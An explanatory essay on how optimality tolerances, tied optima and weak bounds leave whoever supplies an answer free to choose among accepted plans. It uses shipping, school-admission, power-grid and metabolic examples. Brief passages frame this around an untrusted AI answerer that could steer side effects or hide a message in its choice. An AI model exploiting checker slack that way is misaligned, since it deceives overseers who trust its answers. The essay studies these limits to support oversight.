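# Tolerances and ties in optimization: how much choice they leave to whoever supplies the answer

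## What a checker accepts and what it leaves open

Mathematical optimization is the search for the best choice among many permitted ones. Grid operators use it to decide which power stations run tomorrow, and kidney exchanges use it to match donors with patients. Somebody writes the problem down, a person or a program solves it, and the answer has to pass a test before anyone acts on it. The test normally checks that a single number, such as total cost, is as low as possible or close to it.

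Many answers often pass the check. Whoever supplies the answer then also decides everything the objective does not measure, such as which of two equally cheap suppliers gets the order. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, first described this concern in a 2010 thought experiment about an untrusted AI system that answers questions, but the optimization problem leaves this freedom to any solver.

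### The terms, and a hundred shipments

A company has one hundred shipments to send. Carrier A charges 10 per shipment, and carrier B charges either 10 or 11, depending on the version of the example. The *objective* is the number the company wants to minimize, here the total bill. A *constraint* is a condition that every plan must meet, here that each shipment goes by exactly one carrier. A *feasible solution* is any plan that meets all the constraints, even one that sends everything by the more expensive carrier. An *optimum* is a feasible solution whose objective value no other feasible solution beats, and there can be more than one.

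The *answerer* is the person or program that supplies a plan, such as a logistics clerk, a commercial solver or an AI system. The *checker* is the procedure that accepts or rejects the plan. For the shipments, the checker could be ten lines of code that confirm each shipment has one carrier, add up the prices and compare the total with a limit.

Setting the limit is harder because it depends on the lowest possible total. A *certificate* is extra data that lets the checker confirm a claim about that total without redoing the search. With A at 10 and B at 11, one line of arithmetic is enough. Every shipment costs at least 10, so every plan costs at least 1,000. A plan that costs exactly 1,000 is therefore optimal, and the checker can confirm this without looking at any other plan.

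The *tolerance* is how far from the optimum, usually in per cent, an answer may be and still pass, and the *accepted set* is everything that passes. Turan, Moret and Bardow (2025), in *ORACLE*, a method for exploring designs of national energy systems, define the same set under the name of near-optimal space. A solution x belongs to it if x meets all the constraints and

cost(x) ≤ (1 + ε) × V,

where V is the optimal cost and ε is the tolerance. At ε = 0 only the optima remain.

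A *side effect* is any consequence of a solution that the objective does not score, including consequences that the answerer intends. In the example, the obvious one is how much business each carrier gets. Real problems always have side effects. As Turan and colleagues point out, models of energy systems do not capture every real-world factor accurately, and social or political factors that are hard to model can make the cheapest design unworkable.

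### Linear and mixed-integer programs

In a *linear program* the objective and the constraints are all linear, which means that each decision contributes in proportion to its size and no decision is multiplied by another. If the hundred shipments were loads of grain that the company could split between carriers, the problem would be a linear program with a hundred variables, each the fraction of one load that goes by B. Solvers reliably handle even very large linear programs. The energy models that Turan and colleagues describe typically have far more than 100,000 variables and take minutes to hours to solve. A linear program with an optimum also has a compact certificate of optimality, which is a set of weights that combines the constraints into a bound equal to the optimal cost.

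A *mixed-integer program* has the same linear form, except that some variables must be whole numbers. For example, a parcel must go entirely by A or entirely by B, and a power station is either on or off. Each parcel's variable is 1 if it goes by B and 0 if it goes by A. With B at 11, the total is 1,000 plus the number of parcels sent by B.

The standard method for mixed-integer programs is branch and bound. The solver splits the problem into cases (shipment 1 goes by A or by B) and drops the whole-number requirement within each case to get a quick estimate of the best that case could offer. It discards any case whose estimate is no better than a plan it has already found. Clarke and Stellato (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization*, describe the two bounds such a solver tracks. The upper bound is the cost of the best plan found so far. The lower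 bound is a cost that the solver has proved no plan can go below. When the two bounds are equal, the best plan found so far is optimal.

They may take a very long time to meet, because mixed-integer programming is *NP-hard*. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a proposed solution is quick to check, even if it took long to find. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, give the example of a completed Sudoku. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as everything in NP, so a fast method for it would yield a fast method for the whole class, but nobody has found one. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains that tens of thousands of problems, including finding the travelling salesman's shortest tour, either all have fast methods or all lack them, and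 that which is true (the P versus NP question) was still unknown in December 2026. NP-hardness describes the worst case, and Fortnow adds that solvers may still do well on the problems people actually have. NP-hardness also doesn't mean that the running time must grow exponentially. OpenAI disproved that long-standing hypothesis in October 2026, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports. The result has had no practical effect so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the new algorithm is still an exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

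A checker can quickly confirm by addition that a plan costs 1,000, but confirming that no plan costs 999 can take as much work as the original search unless somebody supplies a certificate. For mixed-integer programs, nobody knows how to guarantee a short certificate.

### Ties, tolerances and unknown optima

Suppose first that B also charges 10. Every plan then costs 1,000, so every plan is optimal. Since each of the hundred shipments can go either way, there are 2^100 of these *tied optima*, about 1.3 × 10^30. Tightening the tolerance rules none of them out, because they all cost the same. The example is extreme, but ties are common in practice. *Fair integer programming under dichotomous and cardinal preferences* (Demeulemeester, Goossens and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work that found several optima, sometimes many, in standard benchmark programs and in kidney exchange.

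If B charges 11 instead, sending everything by A is the only optimum, at a cost of 1,000. A checker that accepts only the exact optimum then leaves the answerer no choice. With a tolerance of 1%, it accepts any plan costing up to 1,010, so the answerer may send any ten or fewer shipments by B, which allows about 19 trillion different plans.

Checkers allow tolerances because proving the last small gap to optimality can take a lot of computing time. Clarke and Stellato show a run on a problem about switching transmission lines in a power grid, in which the solver found the optimal solution after about 57 seconds but continued until nearly 120 because its upper and lower bounds were still too far apart. They trained a neural network to predict when the solver could safely stop. Over six families of problems, this cut solving time by more than 60% while keeping answers within 0.1% of the optimum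 with 95% probability. That guarantee applies to a solver running normally on problems like those used for calibration, so it would not hold if whoever supplied the answer deliberately chose the stopping point.

Ordinary tolerances are often much smaller than 1%. *Global Optimization of Mixed-Integer Nonlinear Programs with SCIP 8* (2023), which compares several solvers, ran most of them with a relative gap of 0.01%, and also let each constraint be off by up to one millionth. A gap of 0.01% leaves no room to move any of the company's hundred shipments to B, since moving one adds 0.1% to the bill. With 100,000 shipments at the same prices, it would leave room to move a hundred.

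Both cases so far assume that the checker knows the optimum, but often nobody does. Clarke and Stellato distinguish the true optimality gap from the gap a solver can prove. The true gap is the distance between the current plan and the optimum, and the provable gap is the distance between the current plan and the lower bound. Only the provable gap is known while the solver runs, and it is never smaller than the true gap.

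Suppose B still costs 11 per shipment, but nobody has noticed that every shipment must cost at least 10, and the best lower bound anyone can prove is 990. A checker that requires a provable gap of at most 1% accepts only plans costing up to 999.90, so it rejects every plan, including the optimum at 1,000. To get any answer, the company has to relax the requirement to, say, 2%, which admits plans costing up to 1,009.80. The answerer can then put nine shipments on B, even if it had the all-A plan from the start. The checker cannot distinguish whether that plan was the answerer's best effort or a deliberate choice over a better one.

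A weak lower bound leaves a company in a worse position than a tolerance it has granted. If the company regrets a 1% tolerance, it can withdraw it and pay for the extra computing, but it can't fix a weak bound until somebody proves a better one.

### Correct and chosen

When a checker accepts an answer, it confirms something about the answer's score, but not how the answerer chose it from all the acceptable answers. When both carriers charge 10, a plan that gives B every shipment and a plan that gives B none are equally correct, but B's revenue is 1,000 under the first and zero under the second. An auditor could check either plan line by line and find no mistake.

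This freedom need not do harm when the choice doesn't depend on the side effect. If the answerer tosses a fair coin for each shipment, B will get about fifty, and only rarely fewer than forty or more than sixty. The company pays what it would have paid anyway, and neither carrier is favored, even though the answerer has as much freedom as before.

The connection can come from an aim. If B's sales department wrote the scheduling software, the company should expect B to get all hundred shipments, and the checker will pass the plan every time. But an answerer with no aims can produce the same pattern if its search method happens to favour some answers. Demeulemeester and colleagues found an example. A school has three places left and five applicants, two of whom are twins who will only come together. Filling all three places is optimal, and there are four ways to do it: the twins plus any one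 of the other three, or the other three without the twins. A lottery could give every child the same 60% chance by choosing the three single children 40% of the time and each of the remaining combinations 20% of the time. But Gurobi and CPLEX, two widely used commercial solvers, always returned the three single children on their default settings, whatever order the variables came in. A school that used either solver this way and faced the same numbers every year would get an optimal answer each year and always turn the twins away.

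Demeulemeester and colleagues divide the people in a problem into those whom every optimal solution selects, those whom none selects, and those whom only some select. The answerer's choice among optimal solutions affects only the last group. The analyst can identify this group without listing every optimal solution, by solving the problem once, then again for each person with that person's outcome forced the other way, and checking whether the best score is still achievable. For n people, this takes at most n + 1 runs of the solver. All five applicants to the school depend on the answerer's choice, and so do all hundred shipments when the carriers charge the same.

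The owner of a problem often cares about things left out of the model because data was lacking or nobody could agree how to weigh them. Leaving the twins out of the objective therefore doesn't mean the school didn't care about them. Demeulemeester and colleagues assume in their framework that the decision-maker considers all optimal solutions equally desirable, but even if the school does, the choice still matters to the twins.

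Energy planners deliberately ask for many near-optimal designs so that people can weigh what the model left out. Ahanor, Medal and Trapp (2022) argue more generally in *DiversiTree* that a varied set of near-optimal solutions often leads to better outcomes than the single solution most methods return. Planners who see the range can choose among the designs themselves, rather than receive one that may have been selected only by the order in which a solver explored its cases. Asking for alternatives only partly solves the problem, because whoever supplies them also determines which ones appear. Turan and colleagues tested the usual methods of generating alternatives on a model of the Swiss energy system and found that they missed large areas of the near-optimal space.

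## Why an exact optimum is often not unique

The hundred shipments had tied optima only because both carriers charged exactly the same price. Such exact ties are common because people write problems with list prices, identical machines and objectives that count things. Ties would be rare if prices and capacities were random numbers with many decimals.

### A whole edge of best plans

Suppose the company has 100 tons of grain to move and can divide it freely between the carriers. Each charges 10 per ton and can take at most 80 tons. With x tons going by A and y tons by B, the linear program is

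minimize 10x + 10y, subject to x + y ≥ 100, 0 ≤ x ≤ 80 and 0 ≤ y ≤ 80.

On a graph, the feasible plans fill a triangle with corners at (80, 20), (20, 80) and (80, 80). Plans with the same total cost lie on a straight line, and the lines for different costs are parallel, with lower costs closer to the origin. The edge from (80, 20) to (20, 80), where the company ships exactly 100 tons, is parallel to these lines. The lowest-cost line that touches the triangle therefore contains the whole edge, and every plan on the edge costs 1,000. If B charged 11, the lines would tilt, and the corner (80, 20) would be the only cheapest plan.

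With more variables, the optima of a linear program still form a *face* of the feasible region, as Tijssen and Sierksma (1995) explain in *Balinski-Tucker Simplex Tableaus*. A corner is a face of dimension 0, an edge has dimension 1 and a flat side of a solid has dimension 2. The dimension of the optimal face is the number of independent directions in which the answerer can change the plan without changing the cost. Any blend of two optimal plans is also optimal, so a linear program with more than one optimum has infinitely many. For a hundred splittable loads at equal rates, the optimal face is the entire feasible region and has dimension 100.

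The certificate of optimality also describes this face, so a checker that has the certificate has a description of every tied optimum. Multiplying the constraint x + y ≥ 100 by 10 gives 10x + 10y ≥ 1,000, which proves that no plan costs less than 1,000. The certificate therefore puts a weight of 10 on the 100-ton requirement and zero on the carriers' limits. A feasible plan is optimal if and only if it leaves no slack in any constraint with a positive weight, which here means that it ships exactly 100 tons.

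### Testing for a second optimum

Nobody has to draw a graph to find out whether an optimum is unique. Mangasarian and Recht restate a test that Mangasarian published in 1979. Take the linear program that minimizes hᵀx subject to Gx = g and Px ≥ q, and let x̄ be an optimum. Let P_eq be the rows of P that hold with equality at x̄. Then x̄ is the only optimum if and only if no nonzero direction z satisfies

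Gz = 0, P_eq z ≥ 0 and hᵀz ≤ 0.

For an optimum to be unique, every move that keeps the equations true and respects the inequalities with no slack left must raise the cost. At (80, 20) in the grain problem, moving one ton from A to B meets these constraints without raising the cost, so there is another optimum. If B's price is 11, the same move adds 1 to the cost, and every other move that meets the constraints also raises it, so (80, 20) is unique.

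The method in Appa's *On the uniqueness of solutions to linear programs* (2002) covers every direction with one extra linear program, since trying them all individually is impossible. The extra program's optimal value is positive exactly when the original problem has another optimum, and in that case the method also produces one.

In the grain problem, such a program can start from the corner (80, 20), where A's 80-ton limit is the only constraint with both no slack and zero weight in the certificate. The program then maximizes the slack in that limit while holding the total cost at 1,000. The maximum is 60 unused tons at A, reached by the plan (20, 80) at the other end of the edge. If the maximum had been zero, the corner would have been the only optimum.

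Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The uniqueness test therefore takes about as long as solving the problem again. If the variables must be whole numbers, this shortcut is not available, and deciding whether an optimum is unique can be as hard as finding one.

### Tied prices

The weights in a certificate also work as prices. In the grain problem, the weight of 10 on the 100-ton requirement is what it would cost to require one more ton. There can be more than one optimal set of prices even when the plan is unique, which matters wherever people are paid according to them.

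Suppose A charges 10 a ton, B charges 12, and the company has exactly 80 tons to move. The only optimal plan sends everything by A. An 81st ton would have to go by B and would cost 12, while dropping the 80th would save only 10, so any price from 10 to 12 gives a valid certificate. If the company bills its customers at such a price, it can collect anything from 800 to 960 for the same shipments, and a checker that tests only optimality will accept any amount in that range.

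According to Szilágyi's *On the uniqueness of the optimal solution in linear programming* (2006), the condition for a unique set of weights is that the constraints that hold with equality at an optimal plan are linearly independent, meaning none is a combination of the others. Here the requirement to ship 80 tons, A's limit and the rule that B can't carry a negative amount all meet at one point in a plane. Two lines are enough to fix that point, so one of the three is surplus.

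Tijssen and Sierksma prove that this surplus equals the dimension of the set of valid prices. They define the *degeneracy degree* of a face as the number of constraints that hold with equality on it, plus its dimension, minus the number of variables. In this example the degree is 3 + 0 − 2 = 1, and the valid prices form a line segment, which has dimension 1, so a unique plan does not guarantee unique prices. Likewise, the degeneracy degree of the set of valid prices equals the dimension of the set of optimal plans.

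### Interchangeable parts, round numbers and counts

A tie between two carriers depends on their prices, but interchangeable parts produce ties at any price. If a factory has ten identical machines and ten different workloads, it can assign the workloads in 3,628,800 ways at the same cost. The choice among these doesn't matter if the machines really are identical, but the ties occur even if the machines are identical only in the data. If a rostering program records only nurses' qualifications and pay, two nurses who match on both can swap shifts without changing the roster's score, even though the swap may change which of them works on Christmas Day.

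Rounding also creates ties. If the carriers' real costs are 9.80 and 10.20, a company that rounds both to 10 turns a problem with one optimum into one with 2^100 optima. Whole-number costs can also force plans to tie, even when the individual costs differ. A hundred yes-or-no decisions that each cost between 1 and 1,000 allow 2^100 plans but at most 100,001 different totals, so on average more than 10^25 plans share each total. The lowest total is not necessarily shared, since without constraints, saying no to everything is the only plan that costs nothing. But constraints usually rule out such extremes and push the optimum towards totals that many plans can reach.

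Some objectives don't depend on the order of jobs or on who benefits. A workshop may want to finish its last job as early as possible. If one machine has five jobs to do, all 120 orders finish at the same time, though customers would care whether they were first or fifth. Kidney exchanges typically maximize the number of transplants, as Demeulemeester and colleagues note. Two plans with forty transplants each then tie, even if they help different patients.

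### Which optimum comes back

The simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programs, moves from corner to corner and stops at an optimal one. Interior-point methods, the main alternative, move through the inside of the feasible region and tend towards the centre of the optimal face. On the grain problem with equal prices, the simplex method returns (80, 20) or (20, 80), so Carrier A earns 800 or 200. An interior-point method approaches (50, 50), which earns Carrier A 500. Many solvers follow an interior-point run with a step that moves the result to a corner, so knowing which method ran may not be enough to predict the outcome.

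The simplex method's choice among optimal corners is arbitrary and usually unpredictable, according to Gamrath, Berthold and Salvagnin's *An exploratory computational analysis of dual degeneracy in mixed-integer programming* (2020). They mention one exception, a lexicographic rule for choosing each step, which practitioners rarely use because it performs worse.

In mixed-integer programming, a tie can affect the rest of the search. The solver splits the problem into cases and uses the solution of each case's *relaxation*, the linear program without the whole-number requirement, to decide how to split it further. If the relaxation has tied optima, a small change in the code, the random seed or the order of the input can lead the solver to a different one, and then to different splits. If the whole-number problem also has tied optima, the solver may return a different solution.

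An unpredictable choice isn't necessarily random, though. Shuffling the input would not have given the twins in the school example a fair chance, because the solvers rejected them whatever the input order.

Modellers also discard some optima to save time. With two identical machines, they may add a rule that machine 1 gets at least as much work as machine 2. This *symmetry-breaking* rule removes mirror images from the search without changing the best score, but whoever runs machine 1 never has the lighter load. Demeulemeester and colleagues warn about such rules and about dominance rules, which keep only the optima with some convenient property. Both kinds can remove optima of the original problem. An auditor who then checks whom the remaining optima select could wrongly conclude that a person never had a chance. A rule that every optimum already satisfies removes none of them, so it can't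 cause this error.

### How common ties are in test problems

Gamrath and colleagues measured ties in 496 mixed-integer programs from standard test collections, one of which consists mainly of problems that users had submitted to a public solving service. They examined each problem's relaxation after the solver SCIP had simplified and tightened the problem, but before SCIP started splitting it into cases.

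Their measure relies on the *reduced cost* of a variable at one of its limits, which is the change in total cost per unit when the variable moves off that limit and the other variables adjust. In the grain problem at (80, 20), moving a ton away from A changes the cost by zero, which indicates a possible tie. Specialists call this dual degeneracy.

SCIP solved 56 of the problems before Gamrath and colleagues could take the measurement. Of the other 440, 385 (87.5%) had at least one variable resting at a limit with zero reduced cost. The share of variables at a limit that had zero reduced cost tended towards the extremes. It was at most 10% in 158 problems and above 90% in 119. In 13 it was 100%, because the objective was zero from the start or became zero during simplification, so every feasible solution was equally good. The average share barely changed as the problems were split into cases,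 from 45.8% at the start to 45.7% a hundred levels down.

A zero reduced cost doesn't guarantee that the variable can move, since another constraint may block it. Gamrath and colleagues therefore also minimized and maximized each variable that a nonzero reduced cost had not already fixed, while holding the cost at its optimum. This gives the variable's exact range on the optimal face. Among the problems whose search went at least 20 levels deep, half had 80% or more of the remaining whole-number variables free to move, and 8.3% had none.

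These ties occur in relaxations, and they do not translate directly into ties between usable answers. Suppose x and y are yes-or-no variables, and we maximize 2x + y subject to 2x + y ≤ 2. In the relaxation, every point from (1, 0) to (0.5, 1) scores 2, but (1, 0) is the only whole-number solution that does. Conversely, if we maximize x + y subject to x + 3y ≤ 3 and 3x + y ≤ 3, the relaxation has a single optimum at (0.75, 0.75), while the whole-number optima (1, 0) and (0, 1) tie. The 87.5% therefore shows how often a solver has to make an arbitrary choice along the way, but does not estimate how often the final answer is tied with another.

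### Ties in models of living cells

Biologists study ties in linear programs with no whole-number requirement, where this difficulty doesn't arise. Their models describe a cell as a network of chemical reactions, each running at some rate, or *flux*. In a steady state the cell uses up each internal substance as fast as it makes it, which gives one linear equation per substance. *Flux balance analysis* looks for the fluxes v that

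maximize growth, subject to Sv = 0 and v_min ≤ v ≤ v_max,

where the matrix S records how much of each substance each reaction makes or consumes. There are typically more unknown fluxes than substances, as *Constraint-based stoichiometric modelling from single organisms to microbial communities* points out, so the equations alone don't determine the fluxes. Maximizing growth often doesn't either, because cells have several chemical routes to the same product.

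*The effects of alternate optimal solutions in constraint-based genome-scale metabolic models* (Mahadevan and Schilling, 2003) measured this freedom in a model of the bacterium *E. coli* growing on glucose, lactate or acetate. Its technique, *flux variability analysis*, fixes growth at its maximum and then minimizes and maximizes the flux through each reaction in turn, which takes two linear programs per reaction. Gamrath and colleagues later applied the same calculation to their test problems.

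*Escher-FBA*, a web application for such models, illustrates the result with a small *E. coli* network whose growth is held just below the maximum. One reaction in the main pathway for breaking down sugar can run only between 15.44 and 16.68 units. Another, in a side route, can run from 0 to 2.64, so the cell can grow equally well with or without it.

Across a whole cell, the freedom is substantial but concentrated in a minority of reactions. In *Genome-Scale In Silico Models of E. coli Have Multiple Equivalent Phenotypic States*, Reed and Palsson (2004) computed 56,756 optimal solutions for an *E. coli* model under 136 growth conditions, stopping at 500 per condition. On average, an optimal solution used 294 of the 931 internal reactions, and 49 fluxes varied between the optima for a given condition. Under all but two of the conditions, what the cell took in and gave off was the same in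 every optimum, so measuring the culture from outside would rarely show which optimum the solver had picked.

Reed and Palsson also compared their samples with the exact ranges. For growth with oxygen, the first 150 solutions revealed every flux that could vary, but for some food sources even 500 solutions understated how far the fluxes could vary. An incomplete list of alternative optima can therefore understate how much choice the answerer has.

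In other models the choice of optimum changes the cell's visible behaviour. Loghmani, Veith and colleagues (2022), in *Inspecting the Solution Space of Genome-Scale Metabolic Models*, studied *Enterococcus faecalis*, a bacterium that ferments sugar into lactate or into a mixture of other products. They set one variable flux at a time to ten random values within its range and solved the model again. Without experimental data, the solutions ranged from pure lactate fermentation to none, all with the same growth. Specifying the growth medium ruled out the lactate-free solutions, but the model still often produced pure lactate fermentation, whereas real cultures produce a mixture.

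Adding the measured uptake and production rates removed the ambiguity for the normal strain. For a mutant strain, the optimal solutions still ranged from almost all lactate to less than half lactate. Only 2.8% of the mutant model's ethanol production values were within 10% of the measured rate. Loghmani and colleagues recommend that biologists call such a result "an optimal" flux distribution, not "the optimal" one.

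They also found that exact ties are awkward to measure on a computer. In one version of the model, a parameter was at the edge of what was feasible. When they required exactly 100% of the best growth, the software failed to compute the ranges of several reactions, and the set of optima looked smaller than it was. Accepting 99.9% avoided the failure but also allowed solutions slightly worse than optimal.

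Biologists often relax the growth requirement. *IGM*, a 2026 method for adding gene-activity data to such models, requires a solution to reach a share p of the best growth, so p = 1 keeps only exact optima. *Genome-Scale Reconstruction and Analysis of the Metabolic Network in the Hyperthermophilic Archaeon Sulfolobus Solfataricus* models a microbe from hot springs. In that model, 294 of the 352 active reactions had only one possible rate at the exact optimum, compared with 209 at 95% of the best growth.

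## How many answers a tolerance admits

A tolerance leaves more choice than ties alone, and it leaves some choice even when the exact optimum is unique. How much it adds depends on how many separate decisions a plan contains and how quickly the objective value worsens as the plan moves away from the optimum.

### Counting the accepted plans

With A at 10 and B at 11, a 1% tolerance lets the answerer send up to ten of the hundred shipments by B. There are C(100, k) ways to choose which k shipments go by B, so the number of accepted plans is

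C(100, 0) + C(100, 1) + … + C(100, 10) ≈ 1.9 × 10^13.

About 89% of these plans put exactly ten shipments on B, because there are far more ways to choose ten shipments than nine or fewer. Picking an accepted plan at random would therefore almost always use nearly the whole tolerance.

At a tolerance of 0.1%, only 101 plans pass: the all-A plan and the hundred plans that move one shipment to B. At 5%, more than half of all 2^100 plans pass, and at 10% all of them do, including the plan that gives B everything.

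The count also grows with the size of the problem. With 100,000 shipments and a tolerance of 0.01%, the answerer can move any hundred of them, which allows about 10^342 plans. A tolerance that looks strict can therefore admit far more answers to a large problem than a loose tolerance admits to a small one.

The number of accepted plans limits how long a message an answerer could hide in its choice, but it is a poor guide to what anyone could gain. B gets at most ten shipments, worth 110, whichever of the 19 trillion plans the answerer picks.

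Few whole-number problems have such a simple formula, but a solver can still list the accepted plans. One way is to use a version of branch and bound that keeps searching after it finds a plan and discards only the cases whose estimate is above the cost limit. Another is to solve the problem repeatedly, each time adding a constraint that at least one yes-or-no decision must differ from the plan just found.

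Both methods work only for small accepted sets. A program that listed a million plans a second would need more than seven months to list those for the hundred shipments. Methods such as DiversiTree search for a small, varied set instead.

The analyst can also use the added constraint to measure how far an accepted plan can be from the optimum. This distance is the largest d for which some accepted plan differs from the optimum in at least d decisions. For the shipments with a 1% tolerance, it is ten. Two accepted plans can differ from each other in twenty shipments, since each can move a different ten.

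### The range of a side effect

A linear program with any room to move has infinitely many accepted plans, so counting them is no use. The analyst can measure how far each side effect can vary instead. Suppose the program minimizes cᵀx subject to Ax ≤ b, and the side effect is also linear, such as the tonnage that goes by B. Write the side effect as sᵀx. The *range calculation* minimizes and then maximizes

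sᵀx, subject to Ax ≤ b and cᵀx ≤ (1 + ε)V.

The accepted set, also called the *near-optimal set*, contains every feasible answer whose objective value is within the tolerance of the optimum. Minimizing and then maximizing a quantity over this set shows how much that quantity can vary among accepted answers. Each of the two runs is about as hard as solving the original problem. Flux variability analysis applies this calculation to the reaction rates in a metabolic network, with growth as the objective.

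In the grain problem with B at 11 per ton, the unique optimum is to send 80 tons by A and 20 by B, at a cost of 1,020. A 1% tolerance allows any plan that costs up to 1,030.20, so B can carry between 20 and 30.2 tons and earn between 220 and 332.20. Whoever supplies the answer can therefore raise B's revenue by up to 51% while raising the company's cost by 1%.

Neumann and Brown (2019) point out in *The Near-Optimal Feasible Space of a Renewable Power System Model* that every value between the two ends is also possible, because any blend of two accepted plans is also accepted. Whole-number problems don't have this property. If a plan must either include a 1,000-megawatt power station or leave it out, the station's capacity can be 0 or 1,000 megawatts but nothing in between. The method for mapping entire near-optimal sets in *Modeling all alternative solutions for highly renewable energy systems*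 (Pedersen, Victoria and colleagues, 2021) is therefore unsuitable for mixed-integer programs.

The ends of different ranges usually can't occur together. Any one of the hundred shipments can go by B, but no accepted plan sends more than ten that way. Listing the ranges separately therefore overstates how much choice the answerer has.

Blending also limits what a company gains by tightening a tolerance. A plan halfway between the optimum and the accepted plan that gives B the most uses half the slack and gives B half the extra tonnage. Halving the tolerance of a linear program therefore removes at most half of the range, and it may remove much less.

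### How steeply the cost rises

When a linear program has a unique optimum, the optimum is a corner, and the cost rises along every edge that leads away from it. Let κ be the smallest rise per unit of distance along any of these edges. Any other feasible plan can be reached from the corner by adding up moves in the edge directions, so a plan at distance d costs at least κd more than the optimum. If the checker allows an absolute slack of Δ above the optimal cost, then

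distance from the optimum ≤ Δ/κ.

Dividing the tolerance by 100 also divides this bound by 100. But κ can be very small. If B charged 10.01 per ton, moving a ton from A to B would add only 0.01 to the bill. The answerer could then move all 60 tons that B still has room for and raise the bill by only about 0.06%.

Near a smooth minimum, small changes to the answer barely raise the objective. Suppose each of two carriers charges a total of 0.2q² for q tons, so that each further ton costs more than the last. The cheapest way to ship 100 tons is then to send 50 by each carrier, for 1,000 in total. Moving t tons from one carrier to the other adds 0.4t². A 1% tolerance therefore allows a move of up to 5 tons, and a 0.01% tolerance still allows half a ton. Making the tolerance a hundred times tighter reduces the largest allowed move only by a factor of ten.

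The general version of this uses *strong convexity*. If an objective f is μ-strongly convex, it rises from its minimum x* at least as fast as a parabola:

f(x) ≥ f(x*) + (μ/2)‖x − x*‖².

If f(x) exceeds f(x*) by at most Δ, it follows that

‖x − x*‖ ≤ √(2Δ/μ).

For the two carriers, μ is 0.8 when the move is measured in tons. With Δ = 10, the bound is √(20/0.8) = 5 tons, exactly the move found above.

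### Trees, pairings and tours

A plan made of many yes-or-no decisions can behave as if it had curvature, even though a single such decision has none. In *Dynamic Programming Optimization over Random Data*, Aldous, Bordenave and Lelarge (2018) work through a case with independent choices that carries over to the shipments. Suppose A always charges 10, while B's price varies evenly between 9 and 11 across shipments. The cheapest plan uses the cheaper carrier each time and costs 9.75 per shipment on average.

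An answerer can change a share δ of these choices at the least cost by switching the shipments whose two prices are closest. Shipments with a price gap below δ make up a share δ of the total, and their average gap is δ/2, so the extra cost averaged over all shipments is δ²/2. With a 1% tolerance, the answerer can change about 44% of the choices, and with 0.01% about 4.4%. When B always charged 11, the same tolerances allowed changes to only 10% and 0.1% of a large number of shipments. They allow more changes here because the two carriers nearly tie on some shipments.

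Aldous and Percus (2003), in *Scaling and Universality in Continuous Length Combinatorial Optimization*, studied the same relationship for three problems on random points. A *minimum spanning tree* is the shortest set of links that connects all the points. A *minimum matching* pairs up the points with the smallest total distance between partners. The travelling salesman's tour is the shortest route that visits every point once and returns to the start. For each problem, they looked at how much longer than the optimum a solution must be if a share δ of its links differs from the optimum. For small δ, this extra length grows as δ² for spanning trees and as δ³ for matchings and tours.

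The reasoning for trees is the same as for shipments. Adding a link to a tree closes a loop, and removing the longest other link in that loop leaves a new tree. The swap lengthens the tree by the difference between the two links' lengths. The number of swaps that add less than a small length β is proportional to β, and they add about β/2 each on average. The share of links changed therefore grows in proportion to β, and the total added length in proportion to β².

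If two points in a matching form a new pair, their old partners both need new partners too, so the changes run through the matching in chains. To find the changes that add the least length, Aldous and Percus add a penalty λ to every link in the optimal solution and solve the problem again. The share of links that change is proportional to λ in a spanning tree but grows as √λ in a matching, so a small penalty displaces many more links in a matching. The matching's extra length grows as λ^(3/2), and therefore as the cube of that share.

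They give figures for matchings in a simplified model where the distances between points are independent random numbers. An optimal link has an average length of π²/6, or about 1.645, and changing a share δ of the links adds about 2.3δ³ to that average. A 1% tolerance allows an extra 0.0164, and solving

2.3δ³ = 0.0164

gives δ ≈ 0.19. The answerer can therefore change about 19% of the pairs. A tolerance of 0.1% allows about 9%, and 0.01% still allows about 4%.

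The 19% is close to a simulated value, since the simulation found an extra cost of 0.017 when 19% of the links changed. The smallest share in the simulation was 11%, so the 4% depends on the cubic law holding below that.

Mathematicians have proved only part of this. Aldous and colleagues report a proof of the exponent 2 for spanning trees on random points in two or more dimensions, and they add a proof for a problem in which the solver picks items from a row, gets a reward for each, and incurs a random penalty whenever it picks two neighbours. The exponent 3 is unproved. In the simplified model, it comes from simulation and a technique from statistical physics that Aldous and colleagues describe as non-rigorous but generally regarded as accurate. For tours through points in space, Aldous and Percus found exact solutions to 100 random 512-point problems in each of two, three and four dimensions,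 and their fitted exponents lay between 2.94 and 3.24.

Aldous and Percus suggest that the exponent separates very simple problems from harder ones. This division differs from the usual one by computational complexity, since matching and the traveling salesman problem both have exponent 3, even though the best matching can be found in polynomial time and finding the best tour is NP-hard. A problem that is easy to solve exactly can therefore leave as much choice to whoever supplies the answer as a hard one.

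### Essentially unique optima

Another result seems to suggest, by contrast, that a small tolerance leaves little choice. *The ζ(2) Limit in the Random Assignment Problem* (Aldous, 2000) studies how to assign n jobs to n machines, one each, when every combination has a random cost. It proves that the lowest average cost per job tends to π²/6 as n grows. It also proves *asymptotic essential uniqueness*, which means that every almost-optimal assignment agrees with the optimal one on all but a small proportion of the jobs. More exactly, for every share δ > 0 there is an ε > 0 such that, in the limit of large n, any assignment that differs from the optimum on at least a share δ of the jobs costs at least ε more per job on average.

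An optimum can be essentially unique and still leave 19% of the pairs undetermined at a 1% tolerance. Essential uniqueness requires only that the extra cost be positive for every positive δ, and 2.3δ³ meets that requirement. Changing 1% of the pairs adds only 0.0000023 per pair to the cost, or 0.00014% of the total. A checker would need a tolerance about 70 times tighter than the 0.01% in the solver comparison described earlier to ensure that 99% of the pairs match the optimum. In a matching with a million pairs, even 4% is 40,000 pairs.

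Some problems have even less uniqueness. Aldous and Percus give the example of finding the fastest route from one corner of a square grid of streets to the opposite corner, moving only up or right, when each street takes a random time. Some routes share almost no streets with the fastest one, yet their extra time per street shrinks to zero as the grid grows.

Chatterjee and Ray (2024), in *On the stability of solutions to random optimization problems under small perturbations*, describe a *multiple valley property*, in which a problem has many substantially different solutions whose values differ from the best by a fraction that shrinks toward zero as the problem grows. Chatterjee had earlier proved it for several models, including the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model from physics, which amounts to splitting people into two camps when every pair has a random degree of liking or dislike. If such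 a problem is large enough, very different answers fall within any fixed percentage tolerance, however small.

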